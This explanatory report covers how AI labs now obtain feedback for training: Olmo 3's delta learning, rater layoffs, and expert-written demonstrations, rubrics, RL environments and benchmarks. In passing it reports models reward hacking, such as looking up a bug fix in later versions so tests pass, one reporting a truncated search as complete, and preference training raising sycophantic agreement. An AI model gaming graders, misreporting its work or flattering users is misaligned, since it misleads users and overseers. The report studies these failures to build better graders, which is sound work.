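For the reasoning version of its next model, the institute dropped even the AI judge at the preference stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team collected two answers to each prompt, one from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. The team treated the larger model's answer as the better one without having a person or an AI judge compare them.

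This is called delta learning, and the idea behind it is that the difference between two answers matters more than how good either one is. When the team trained Olmo 3 to imitate more of the large model's answers, it got worse. Training on the contrast between the large and small models' answers raised its score on AIME 2025, a math competition, from 66.2% to 70.7%. (Its score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 83.9% to 80.6%.)

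The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, uses AI judges as well as delta learning. The main sources of feedback for the two versions were:

| Training data | Amount | What determines the better answer or the score |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, reasoning version | 200,000 pairs | The larger model's answer wins |
| Preferences, chat version | 125,000 pairs | The larger model's answer wins |
| Preferences, chat version | 125,000 pairs | A GPT model as judge |
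| Reinforcement learning, reasoning version: math | 30,186 prompts | A known answer |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning version: exact instructions | 30,186 prompts | A program that checks each constraint |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning version: code | 23,110 prompts | Software tests |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning version: general chat | 21,387 prompts | Qwen3 32B as judge, sometimes with a reference answer |

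About 80% of the reinforcement learning prompts have a mechanical check. For several of the coding datasets, a model rewrote the problems, solved them and wrote the tests used as checks. The team kept a problem if the model's solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and threw out the tests that the solution failed.

Doing without a judge has drawbacks. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 model went along with users' mistakes more than twice as often after the preference stage as before it, and this sycophantic agreement stayed high through reinforcement learning. A version trained only on the judged pairs was less sycophantic than one trained only on the unjudged pairs.

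*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared the two approaches on several other models. Judged answers from many models improved every model on average. Unjudged pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B made half of the models worse and helped the other half little or not at all. Those two Qwen models are much closer in size than the two behind Olmo 3's pairs, which may explain some of the difference. Olmo 3's developers report that judged and unjudged pairs worked well together.

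People still contribute to Olmo 3 in other ways. Many of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Another 7,129 prompts for the reasoning version come from a set of college-level exam questions with answers written by domain experts. Before choosing a final version, the researchers also tried the candidates on their own questions, in what they call "vibe tests".

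Olmo 3 may also benefit from human judgments that other companies paid for. It is trained on answers and preferences from Qwen and GPT, which depend partly on whatever human feedback went into those models. Some of the feedback behind Qwen may come from paid experts, since Chinese labs also buy from American data vendors. A small lab can use a stronger model's judgments in this way, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Olmo 3 therefore shows that a lab can get close to existing models without new human comparisons, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic could stop buying them.

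Researchers who use AI judges don't necessarily want to replace human ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large model instead of human annotators to test ways of choosing which answers to compare. The paper states that the aim was to run large controlled experiments and reduce costs, not to replace human judgment entirely.

### Layoffs of human raters

If AI judges have taken over ordinary comparisons, companies should need fewer generalist raters. But most raters are freelancers, so they would probably just get fewer tasks, which rarely makes the news. Surge was still advertising generalist work in August 2026, so some demand remains. Publicized cuts at Scale, Google's contractors and xAI in 2025 affected about 1,400 people in total, a tiny number compared with Surge's contractors alone.

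Lost business probably explains most of Scale's cuts in July 2025. The company let go of 200 employees and 500 contractors, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. In a memo quoted by GovTech, Droege said Scale had expanded its generative AI business "too quickly over the past year". But OpenAI had begun phasing out its work with Scale a month earlier, after the Meta deal.

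Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI had been turning increasingly to other vendors, such as Mercor, even though Scale had been recruiting people with doctorates and nursing degrees. OpenAI was still buying human work, but from Scale's competitors.

Later in 2025 Scale closed a team of just over a dozen contractors in Dallas who did generalist work, such as improving chatbots' writing. This time Scale blamed an industry shift toward more technical, expert work, according to telecomlive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. Burnaby House's *Scale AI Cuts Generalist AI Team in Dallas* (2026) adds that Scale described the team as a small experiment and invited its members to work on Outlier, its platform for freelancers. Scale may therefore still have wanted generalists, but cheaper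 ones.

Scale has since cut specialized jobs too. In December 2026 it laid off dozens of people from the team that refines and evaluates models for AI developers, including OpenAI and Google. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was restructuring to serve its customers better. Scale has been moving toward work for large companies and governments, so these cuts aren't good evidence that AI replaced the specialists either.

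The reasons for job cuts at Google are less clear. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers for Gemini and for Google's AI search summaries lost their jobs. Most worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. According to HR Grapevine (2025), the only explanation one contractor received was "ramp-down on the project".

Goreja (2025) reports that some workers feared they had trained their own replacements. Internal documents seen by Wired indicated an effort to use the human raters' data to automate the rating, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*. But Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that it wasn't clear whether the automated rater was good enough to take over. Many of the workers instead attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay. They had tried to unionize earlier that year,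 and at least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that they lost their jobs for organizing and speaking up.

Many of these people had specialist training. GlobalLogic required its "super raters" to have a master's degree or a PhD. If AI did replace them, it did so despite their degrees, perhaps because much of their work was judging and polishing ordinary chatbot answers.

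The laid-off raters may not have been supplying training labels. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes Google as saying that raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the layoffs have little to do with whether AI feedback can replace human feedback in training. But rewriting a chatbot's answers sounds more like producing training examples than measuring performance.

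The layoffs at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are the best evidence that developers need fewer generalists. On September 12, 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the people who trained its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). They were xAI's own staff, so a lost contract can't be the reason. In an email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company told them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day it announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, so it probably wasn't trying to save money.

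Neither the email nor the announcement explains who or what would do the generalists' work. AI judges are the obvious candidate, but xAI may have decided that Grok was already good enough at ordinary conversation and needed to improve at medicine and finance.

xAI kept hiring specialists into 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes job postings that March for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, and the company also recruited accountants, scientists and comedians. Then in June it paused this hiring as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A week later its human data team still included hundreds of experts, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports. The pause could mean that xAI had enough specialists, wanted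 to spend less, or planned to hire through vendors as its rivals do.

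## What experts are now paid to produce

Experts now spend much of their time writing, whereas raters in RLHF mostly compare answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer, whom it calls Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that chatbot users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose AI the work would train, and Mercor canceled the project within days.

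Each of Katya's tasks combined a question, a reference answer and a rubric. Vendors sell these together or separately, and most expert work takes one of six forms:

| Product | What the expert supplies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task, and the standard by example | The model learns to imitate it |
| Question with a reference answer | The task and the standard | A program or AI judge compares attempts with the answer |
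| Rubric | The standard, and usually the task | An AI judge checks attempts against each criterion |
| Task in an RL environment | The task and the standard | The model works in a simulated program, and a program or AI judge scores the result |
| Test of a finished model | The task and the standard | The developer measures the model with it instead of training on it |
| Direct grading | A judgment of the model's attempt | The developer trains on the grade, or uses it to measure a model |

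For the first five products, the experts do most of their work before the model makes its attempts, and the developer can then reuse that work as often as it likes.

### Demonstrations: OpenAI's bankers

In October 2025 OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building financial models, the spreadsheets that banks use to work out what a deal is worth. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reports that they earned $150 an hour on the project, code-named Mercury. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and finally one on building a model.

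Once hired, a banker was expected to submit one model a week. The banker wrote a prompt in simple terms and then built the model in Excel, for example of a company's restructuring or initial public offering. The spreadsheets had to follow industry conventions, down to the margin sizes and italicized percentages. A reviewer sent comments, and the banker fixed any problems before OpenAI used the work.

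Developers usually train on demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI also used for the example answers that InstructGPT's labelers wrote. The model sees the prompt and learns to predict the expert's work piece by piece, without a reward or a grader. Demonstrations are therefore useful for tasks where experts can easily produce good work but developers can't build a reliable grader. One person made this point to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts, which requires an expert to set the task but not to solve it.

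El Chmouri does not report how OpenAI used the spreadsheets. OpenAI could have used them as demonstrations, graded the model's attempts against them, or put them in a test. A spokesperson said that outside experts help OpenAI "improve and evaluate" its models.

OpenAI's models have since become better at this kind of work. GPT-5.4 scored a mean of 87.3% on an internal set of spreadsheet tasks for a junior banker, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. In September 2026 the company launched a version of ChatGPT for banks, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* describes as a tool for research, financial modeling and client materials. OpenAI developed it with Morgan Stanley, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*. It is unknown how much the bankers' work contributed to the improvement.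 To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model without that work and compare the two.

### Questions with reference answers

The mathematicians who earned $50 an hour were writing problems with reference answers. The expert has to find a problem that has one right answer and that the model often gets wrong, then solve it correctly. Such problems are becoming harder to find. Once one is written and solved, a program can grade any number of attempts at it for almost nothing.

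The same approach works for some office tasks. In one example from Barber and Denain, the model has to use a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, the data service that traders use, to find the five-year compound annual growth rate of several companies. If a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million in five years, the answer is 10%, and the grader checks for that number. A reference answer can also be a file. When the task is to summarize revenue by region in a spreadsheet, the grader compares the model's spreadsheet with a finished one.

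Even in programming, where software tests work well, the tests miss some of what experts care about. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

Mathematics and programming were the first subjects for this kind of training, because their answers are easy to check. Demand for programming is still high, but one interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking". A founder explained that math problems are easy to write but training on them helps less with other skills. Demand is growing fastest for office work, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a brief.

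Much of this work cannot be checked automatically, so AI developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work looks like, 凤凰网 reports.

### How Surge's experts write a rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI write rubrics. The team made 1,000 prompts for training and 75 for a public test. Each prompt is a long request with many requirements, some of which are unstated or apply only under certain conditions. Business writing makes up 39% of the training prompts and scheduling 22%, so much of this work requires a careful professional but not a doctor or a physicist.

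Before listing a rubric's criteria, an expert writes a prompt and a reference response, reads several models' responses, and restates what the user wants and why. In one of the paper's examples, a user fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request could reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

Next the expert writes between 10 and 40 criteria, with a median of 19. The usual advice is to make each criterion test one thing, but splitting too finely gives credit to wrong answers. Suppose a user wants a meeting with three colleagues at an hour when all of them are free. If the rubric had a separate criterion for each name, a schedule with the right people at the wrong time would earn most of the points. Surge's experts therefore try to make each criterion the smallest unit that still means something. If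 a criterion concerns a fact, they include the correct answer, so the AI judge only has to compare the response with it.

A second expert then reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreements.

The experts also test every criterion on an AI judge before it is used. The criterion's author grades a response by hand and checks whether the judge gives the same grade. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart", which start with the same letter but wouldn't strike readers as alliteration. The author rewrote the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

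A judge that approved everything would agree with the author about a good poem, so agreement on one response isn't enough. The author also alters the response until the correct verdict changes, for instance by adding a line like "soft silver seas", and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

Mistakes by the judge matter more in training than in a test. A model trained with the original criterion might have learned to stop writing "his heart". Worse, if the judge wrongly approved an empty phrase, training would make the model use it more often. Earning a high reward without doing the task well is called reward hacking.

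### From criteria to a reward

Mehta and colleagues divide criteria into three groups. A response should meet all the required criteria, can earn extra credit for meeting bonus criteria, and loses credit for violating penalty criteria. The reward is:

reward = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

The developer chooses α and β to set how much the bonuses and penalties count. If there are 30 criteria and all are required, a response that meets 28 scores 0.93, and one that meets 15 scores 0.50.

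Suppose that α and β are both 0.2, and that the better response also meets one of two bonus criteria and violates one of four penalty criteria. The bonus adds 0.10 and the penalty subtracts 0.05, for a total of 0.98. The score doesn't change when a response misses a bonus criterion or avoids a penalty. In the training run the paper reports for these prompts, every criterion was required, so the reward was the share of criteria met.

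Partial credit is important because even the best model misses at least one criterion on most prompts. If a model meets each of 19 criteria 95% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them only 38% of the time (0.95^19). In June 2026 the best model on the public test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of prompts. These prompts have about 21 criteria each, so a model that independently met each criterion 96% of the time would get about the same score.

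If the criteria were independent, a small model that met each one 58% of the time would meet all 19 about once in 32,000 attempts. The true rate is probably higher, because a model that misunderstands the prompt will fail several criteria at once. Still, if the model were rewarded only for meeting all 19, it would score zero on nearly every attempt and learn almost nothing. With partial credit, some attempts score higher than others, and training can favor those.

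### What the rubrics taught a small model

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the prompts. On prompts held back from training, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times its size met 73.9% without this training.

The model also improved on two tests that other teams had designed. Its score on AdvancedIF, Meta's test of instruction following, rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, it rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, and its score on the part about remembering earlier instructions nearly doubled, from 23.6% to 45.7%. The MultiChallenge gain is a bit surprising because the training prompts were all single messages. The researchers suspect that keeping track of 19 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive together or over the course of a conversation.

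GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, did all the grading during training. Grading one attempt at each of the 900 tasks takes about 17,000 verdicts, and reinforcement learning uses many attempts per task, so paying experts to grade them would be impractical. This is AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI, but with a separate and much longer list of principles for every prompt.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers trained the model only once and warn that they haven't measured how much the results would vary between runs. They also work for Surge, which sells expert rubrics, and one of them founded the company.

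The biggest gap is that the researchers didn't train a second model on the same prompts with AI-written rubrics. The experts' rubrics clearly worked, but cheaper ones might have too. They compare their gain on AdvancedIF with a smaller gain of 6.7 points from an earlier project that used AI-written rubrics. But that project used a different model and training method, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. They also cite separate research that found human rubrics considerably more accurate.

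### Tasks in a simulated workplace

To train a model to do a job, rather than just write text in response to a long prompt, developers put it in an RL environment. Experts write the tasks for these environments.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace that Surge built. CoreCraft is a fictional online shop for computer parts, where the model works in customer support. The model can use 23 tools to search orders, process returns or check whether parts fit together. The shop has more than 2,500 records, including customers, products, warranties and company policies. Some records are incomplete or have conflicting dates, as in a real business.

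One task was to find every order of a certain product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 got exactly ten, which went back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. A careful employee would have searched again. Nothing in the tool's output shows that results are missing, so a developer can train a model to notice missing results only if someone builds this problem into a task and knows the right answer.

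Experts designed CoreCraft's tasks and rubrics, annotators filled its shop with plausible data, and other experts studied where the models' attempts went wrong. A typical rubric criterion is that the response should point out that a computer's power supply is too weak for its graphics card.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, each in a separate copy of the shop. Mehta and colleagues report in the ComplexConstraints paper that GPT-5-mini graded all the attempts, 16,000 per pass through the tasks. As before, the reward was the share of criteria met.

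| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft tasks held back from training, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Calling several software functions at once (BFCL) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service in another shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks in 32 different applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

On the CoreCraft tasks, the trained model did about as well as GPT-5.1, which scored 36.9%. It also improved in another simulated shop, which isn't surprising because the work is so similar. Its gain on Toolathlon is better evidence that it learned something general, because that test includes managing servers and grading coursework.

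Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to realistic, varied tasks and expert-written rubrics. Testing this would mean training the same model in a cheaper version of the shop, with AI-written tasks or simpler rubrics, and they list that experiment as future work. Until someone runs it, the results show only that an environment like this one works.

### Prices and pass rates

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly agreed that a task costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. The environment costs an extra $20,000 or so for a simple copy of a website, and around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. A developer that wants to be the only customer pays four to five times as much.

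Mercor's customers pay about $127 for an hour of an average expert's time, at the company's 2026 margin. At that rate, $200 buys about an hour and a half of work, and $2,000 buys about two working days. Those amounts also have to cover reviewers and checks, so the expert who writes the task probably spends less time on it.

Training on a task costs more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task. The price of a task is therefore between a twelfth and five-sixths of the cost of the compute used to train on it. Zhu and Kang's ratio is much higher, at about three to one, but it counts only the compute for final training runs.

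A developer might choose an expensive task over a cheap one because a faulty task also wastes compute. If a $200 task has a wrong answer or a grader that the model can fool, the developer loses $2,400 of compute on top of the $200. Paying $1,000 for a task that works is cheaper. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this argument, but the argument holds even if compute costs half as much as Mechanize estimates.

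At these prices, the $1 billion that Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending on RL environments would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if spent entirely on tasks. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion in compute. For comparison, Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 at around $19 billion.

The task also has to be hard enough, but not too hard. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, for example because the instructions leave out something essential. Having another person solve the task without seeing the answer can rule this out.

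Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer may drop that task for harder ones. One interviewee suggested buying a mixture of tasks: some the model never solves, some it solves 5% of the time and some it solves 30% of the time. As the model improves, it begins to solve the first group. The mixture includes tasks below the 20% pass rate that Lambert gives as a common minimum, perhaps because harder tasks stay useful for longer.

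The interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality. In one example, a model told to fix a bug in an old version of a program looks up the fix in later versions. The grader's tests pass, but the model has learned to search for answers instead of finding bugs. A founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

Finding experts was easier than managing them, and founders said quality control was the main limit on how fast they could grow. One researcher worried about how to make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs". If an expert asks a chatbot to write the rubric, the developer pays an expert's rate for AI feedback.

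### Tests of finished models

Experts also write tasks and rubrics that developers use to test models rather than train them. One person at an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training tasks outnumbered requests for tests by ten or twenty to one. But vendors publish some of their tests, and these give outsiders the best view of what experts produce.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether AI can do a tax professional's work. Tax experts based its 50 assignments on real situations, created the records and wrote the rubrics. Other experts then checked each assignment in three rounds. An assignment comes with about 30 files, which might include old tax returns, contracts or a photo of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, the client believes their company operates only in Alabama, but the crews' work log shows jobs in five states, so the company could owe taxes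 in the others.

In another assignment, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free, a homeowner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but if the sale is delayed past August 2027, Anna could lose the exemption, and a good adviser would warn her even though she didn't ask. OpenAI's Astra failed to mention this deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. An AI judge could easily check whether a response mentions the deadline, but someone first had to realize that it belonged in the rubric.

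An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model in October 2026, passed 10.8% of the time. A few mistakes are enough to fail an assignment with many criteria, so this rate doesn't mean the model did nine-tenths of the work wrong. Surge also has an interest in publishing tests that models fail, since it sells the data for improving those models.

Other tests give partial credit, which leads to much higher scores. In the test behind Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*, experienced bankers write the rubrics, and a model earns points for each part of a calculation it gets right. If GPT-5.4's 87.3% on OpenAI's banking tasks is also an average share of criteria met, the model could still often miss at least one criterion. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 87.3% of the time would meet all of them in only 7% of attempts.

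Vendors could still write many more tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 existing tests to a government list of 923 occupations and found that they covered at least one task in 208 of them. Those 208 included 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 in healthcare. The tests covered lawyers' tasks well but hardly covered those of legal secretaries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that these tests cover barely or not at all.

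That figure probably overstates the gap. Mercor left out many tests, including those the best models had already mastered, and acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look lower. The list of occupations also includes manual jobs, for which language model developers have little reason to buy tests. And Mercor sells tests, so it would benefit if developers saw a gap to fill.

### Direct grading

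Some experts still judge the model's output directly, as InstructGPT's labelers did. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test, people from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own fields. Other professionals then compared outputs, and OpenAI asked them to justify their choices in writing. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* describes a task in which investment bankers chose the better of two overviews, one written by a professional and the other by an AI. Both covered the competitors in last-mile delivery, the final stage of getting a parcel to a customer.

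A banker comparing reports can prefer one for a reason that nobody thought to include in a rubric. But the judgment applies only to the reports the banker read, so evaluating a new model requires new comparisons. OpenAI therefore also offers an automated grader for the test.

OpenAI uses human comparisons for its own products too. When it released GPT-5.4, it had people compare the model's presentations with those of an earlier model, while for spreadsheets it published a score. As in *GDPval*, OpenAI used people's opinions to measure how good a finished model was, whether or not it also used them in training.

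Some direct grading doesn't require an expert. Mercor canceled Katya's first project and then offered her another. She rated chatbots' conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam, 凤凰网 reports. She had to judge whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone, which a generalist rater could have done in 2022.

Specialists can also explain what went wrong. Surge AI had a risk officer at a major investment bank, with more than ten years of experience, ask models for a presentation about a market crash. From cases like this, its finance experts identified six common kinds of failure. In one, the model could carry out a method correctly but didn't recognize which method the situation called for. If the risk officer had just chosen the better of two presentations, the developer would have learned only which one to favor.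 With the explanation, it can order new tasks where the hard part is choosing the right method.

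## How well AI writes and applies grading standards compared with experts

Once a tax expert had put Anna's August 2027 deadline into the rubric, an AI judge could easily check whether a response mentioned it. This suggests that developers need experts to write grading standards but not to apply them. When the criteria are clear, the best AI judges check long research reports and coding work about as accurately as people do. Whether AI can also write the criteria depends on the task. AI-written rubrics fail badly on answers that researchers picked for being hard to judge, but in one medical experiment, a model trained with them did about as well as one trained with physicians' rubrics.

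### The same judge with two rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written rubrics by having AI judges grade the same answers with different rubrics. It used 1,147 prompts, each with two answers, from public datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. Every pair had to be hard to judge in at least one of three ways: the prompt had many requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident; or AI judges made two or more reasoning errors when comparing the answers.

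Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and kept only the criteria that both supported. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge then chose which of two answers was better without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

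| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The last two columns differ only in the rubric, so the rubric accounts for the whole difference of 22 to 28 points. Extra computing didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% whether it used 4 or 32 AI-written rubrics per prompt, but it reached 75% with just two of the human criteria.

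Zhang and colleagues also had people judge 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubric or one that Gemini had written:

| Who judged | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Switching to Gemini's rubric cost people 31 points and Gemini 29. Switching from a human judge to Gemini cost only 7 to 9. So on these pairs, AI was much worse at writing the standard than at applying it. (The people had to follow the rubric they got, so the 61% doesn't mean they couldn't tell which answer was better.)

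### What AI-written rubrics leave out

One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge using it rejected a response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

Another user wanted Java code that could convert any SQL query to work with a different kind of database. This isn't realistic, and the human rubric required the response to say so. The AI-written rubric treated the request as feasible and required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned.

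Taking requests at face value does the most damage when the model should refuse. In one prompt, a user asked for a graphic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the AI-written one checked that the response included all the details. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 25% of the time with one type of AI-written rubric and 91% of the time with human ones. The 25% score is far worse than guessing because these AI-written rubrics usually favored the response that complied. Only about 80 of the pairs concern safety, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

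Better instructions might fix some of this. The judges in Constitutional AI were given written principles about harm, whereas most of these judges had to work out the rubric from the prompt alone. One method that starts from broad criteria chosen by people recovered 54% of the annotators' criteria, while four other methods recovered 26% to 48%.

With all five methods, more than half of the AI's criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues count these as hallucinations, but some could be sensible criteria that the annotators didn't think of.

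### How much RubricBench proves

The RubricBench pairs are much harder than what an AI judge normally sees. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a rubric. It chose correctly on 55% of the RubricBench pairs but averaged 87% on three broader tests of AI judges. When it wrote its own rubrics, its average on the broader tests fell to 78.5%. This fits the earlier finding that AI judges can replace people for everyday comparisons, and suggests that they don't need a rubric for those comparisons.

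Hard pairs still matter for training. If the judge overrates long, confident answers, training will lead the model to write more of them, and pairs like those in RubricBench will become more common.

A second problem is that people both chose the better answers and wrote the rubrics. If the two groups have similar tastes, the human rubrics have an advantage that has nothing to do with quality. The annotators were nine practitioners and doctoral students, mostly in computing, who had experience evaluating language models. RubricBench therefore shows that careful people write better rubrics than AI does, but it can't show whether a cardiologist would write better ones than a careful generalist.

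The judge models are also fairly old. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, which scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. Those scores are a little better than GPT-5.1's, but still more than 20 points below those of weaker judges using human rubrics. Neither team tested the stronger models released later in 2026.

### Learning rubrics from human preferences

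Sun and colleagues found a way to match the human rubrics without having anyone write them. They argue that a useful criterion separates two similar answers, and that AI-written rubrics fail because they use general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that both answers often meet.

Their method starts with pairs in which the better answer is already known. A model reads both answers and proposes criteria that the better one meets and the worse one doesn't. After removing duplicates, the researchers had a bank of 1,024 criteria. For each new prompt, a small neural network picks the relevant ones from the words in the prompt. An AI judge then compares the two answers on each criterion, and the method adds up the results:

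margin = sum over criteria of (relevance to the prompt × importance × judge's verdict)

The verdict is positive if the judge favors answer A on that criterion and negative if it favors B, so a positive margin means A wins. Training adjusts the relevance and importance values until the better answer wins as often as possible. The researchers then collect the pairs that the method still gets wrong or barely gets right, and have a model write more answers that look good but are worse. They use all of these to find new criteria. They did this for three rounds.

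With these learned rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% as a judge on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% using the human ones. The learned rubrics also worked for other judges, with an average score of 80.6% across five models.

But the method replaces rubric writers with human raters who compare answers, as in RLHF. It learned from 36,591 pairs in HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people marked the better answer. HelpSteer3 is also one of the datasets behind RubricBench, so although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, the method was tested on the same kind of judgments it learned from. A developer that wants rubrics for tax advice would first need a large set of comparisons by tax experts.

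Most of the improvement depends on the importance values. When the researchers gave every selected criterion the same importance, accuracy fell to 64.3%. AI can apparently list reasonable criteria, but it needs human preferences to learn which ones matter most.

A single criterion per prompt was enough to score 81.5%. This surprisingly high score may mean that a few broad rules decide most of the pairs. For example, a rule against adding unrequested content would do well on a test where the worse answer is often much longer.

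The learned and human rubrics also make different mistakes. Each type was right where the other was wrong on about 13% of all pairs. When one user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school, the learned rubric ranked a list of suggestions above the rewritten text, because the bank had no criterion for checking whether the response had done the task. The biggest remaining gap is in safety, where the learned rubrics score 83.8% and the human rubrics 92.5%. HelpSteer3 contains few examples of refusals, and only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety.

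Sun and colleagues tested how well the rubrics pick the better answer, but they didn't use them to train a language model.

### Rubrics for training a medical model

Surge AI's researchers didn't compare their experts' rubrics with AI-written ones for the same prompts, but *Rubrics as Rewards* made such a comparison for medicine. It used HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria.

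The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 of the prompts, giving each copy feedback from a different source. They tested the copies on 1,000 other prompts, using the physicians' criteria.

| Source of feedback | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| AI judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, but the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
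| Rubrics written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones AI wrote from reference answers. The 1.1-point difference is probably noise, though the results have no margins of error. The paper treats reference answers as a substitute for an expert's rubric because they already contain the facts and reasoning that the rubric should check.

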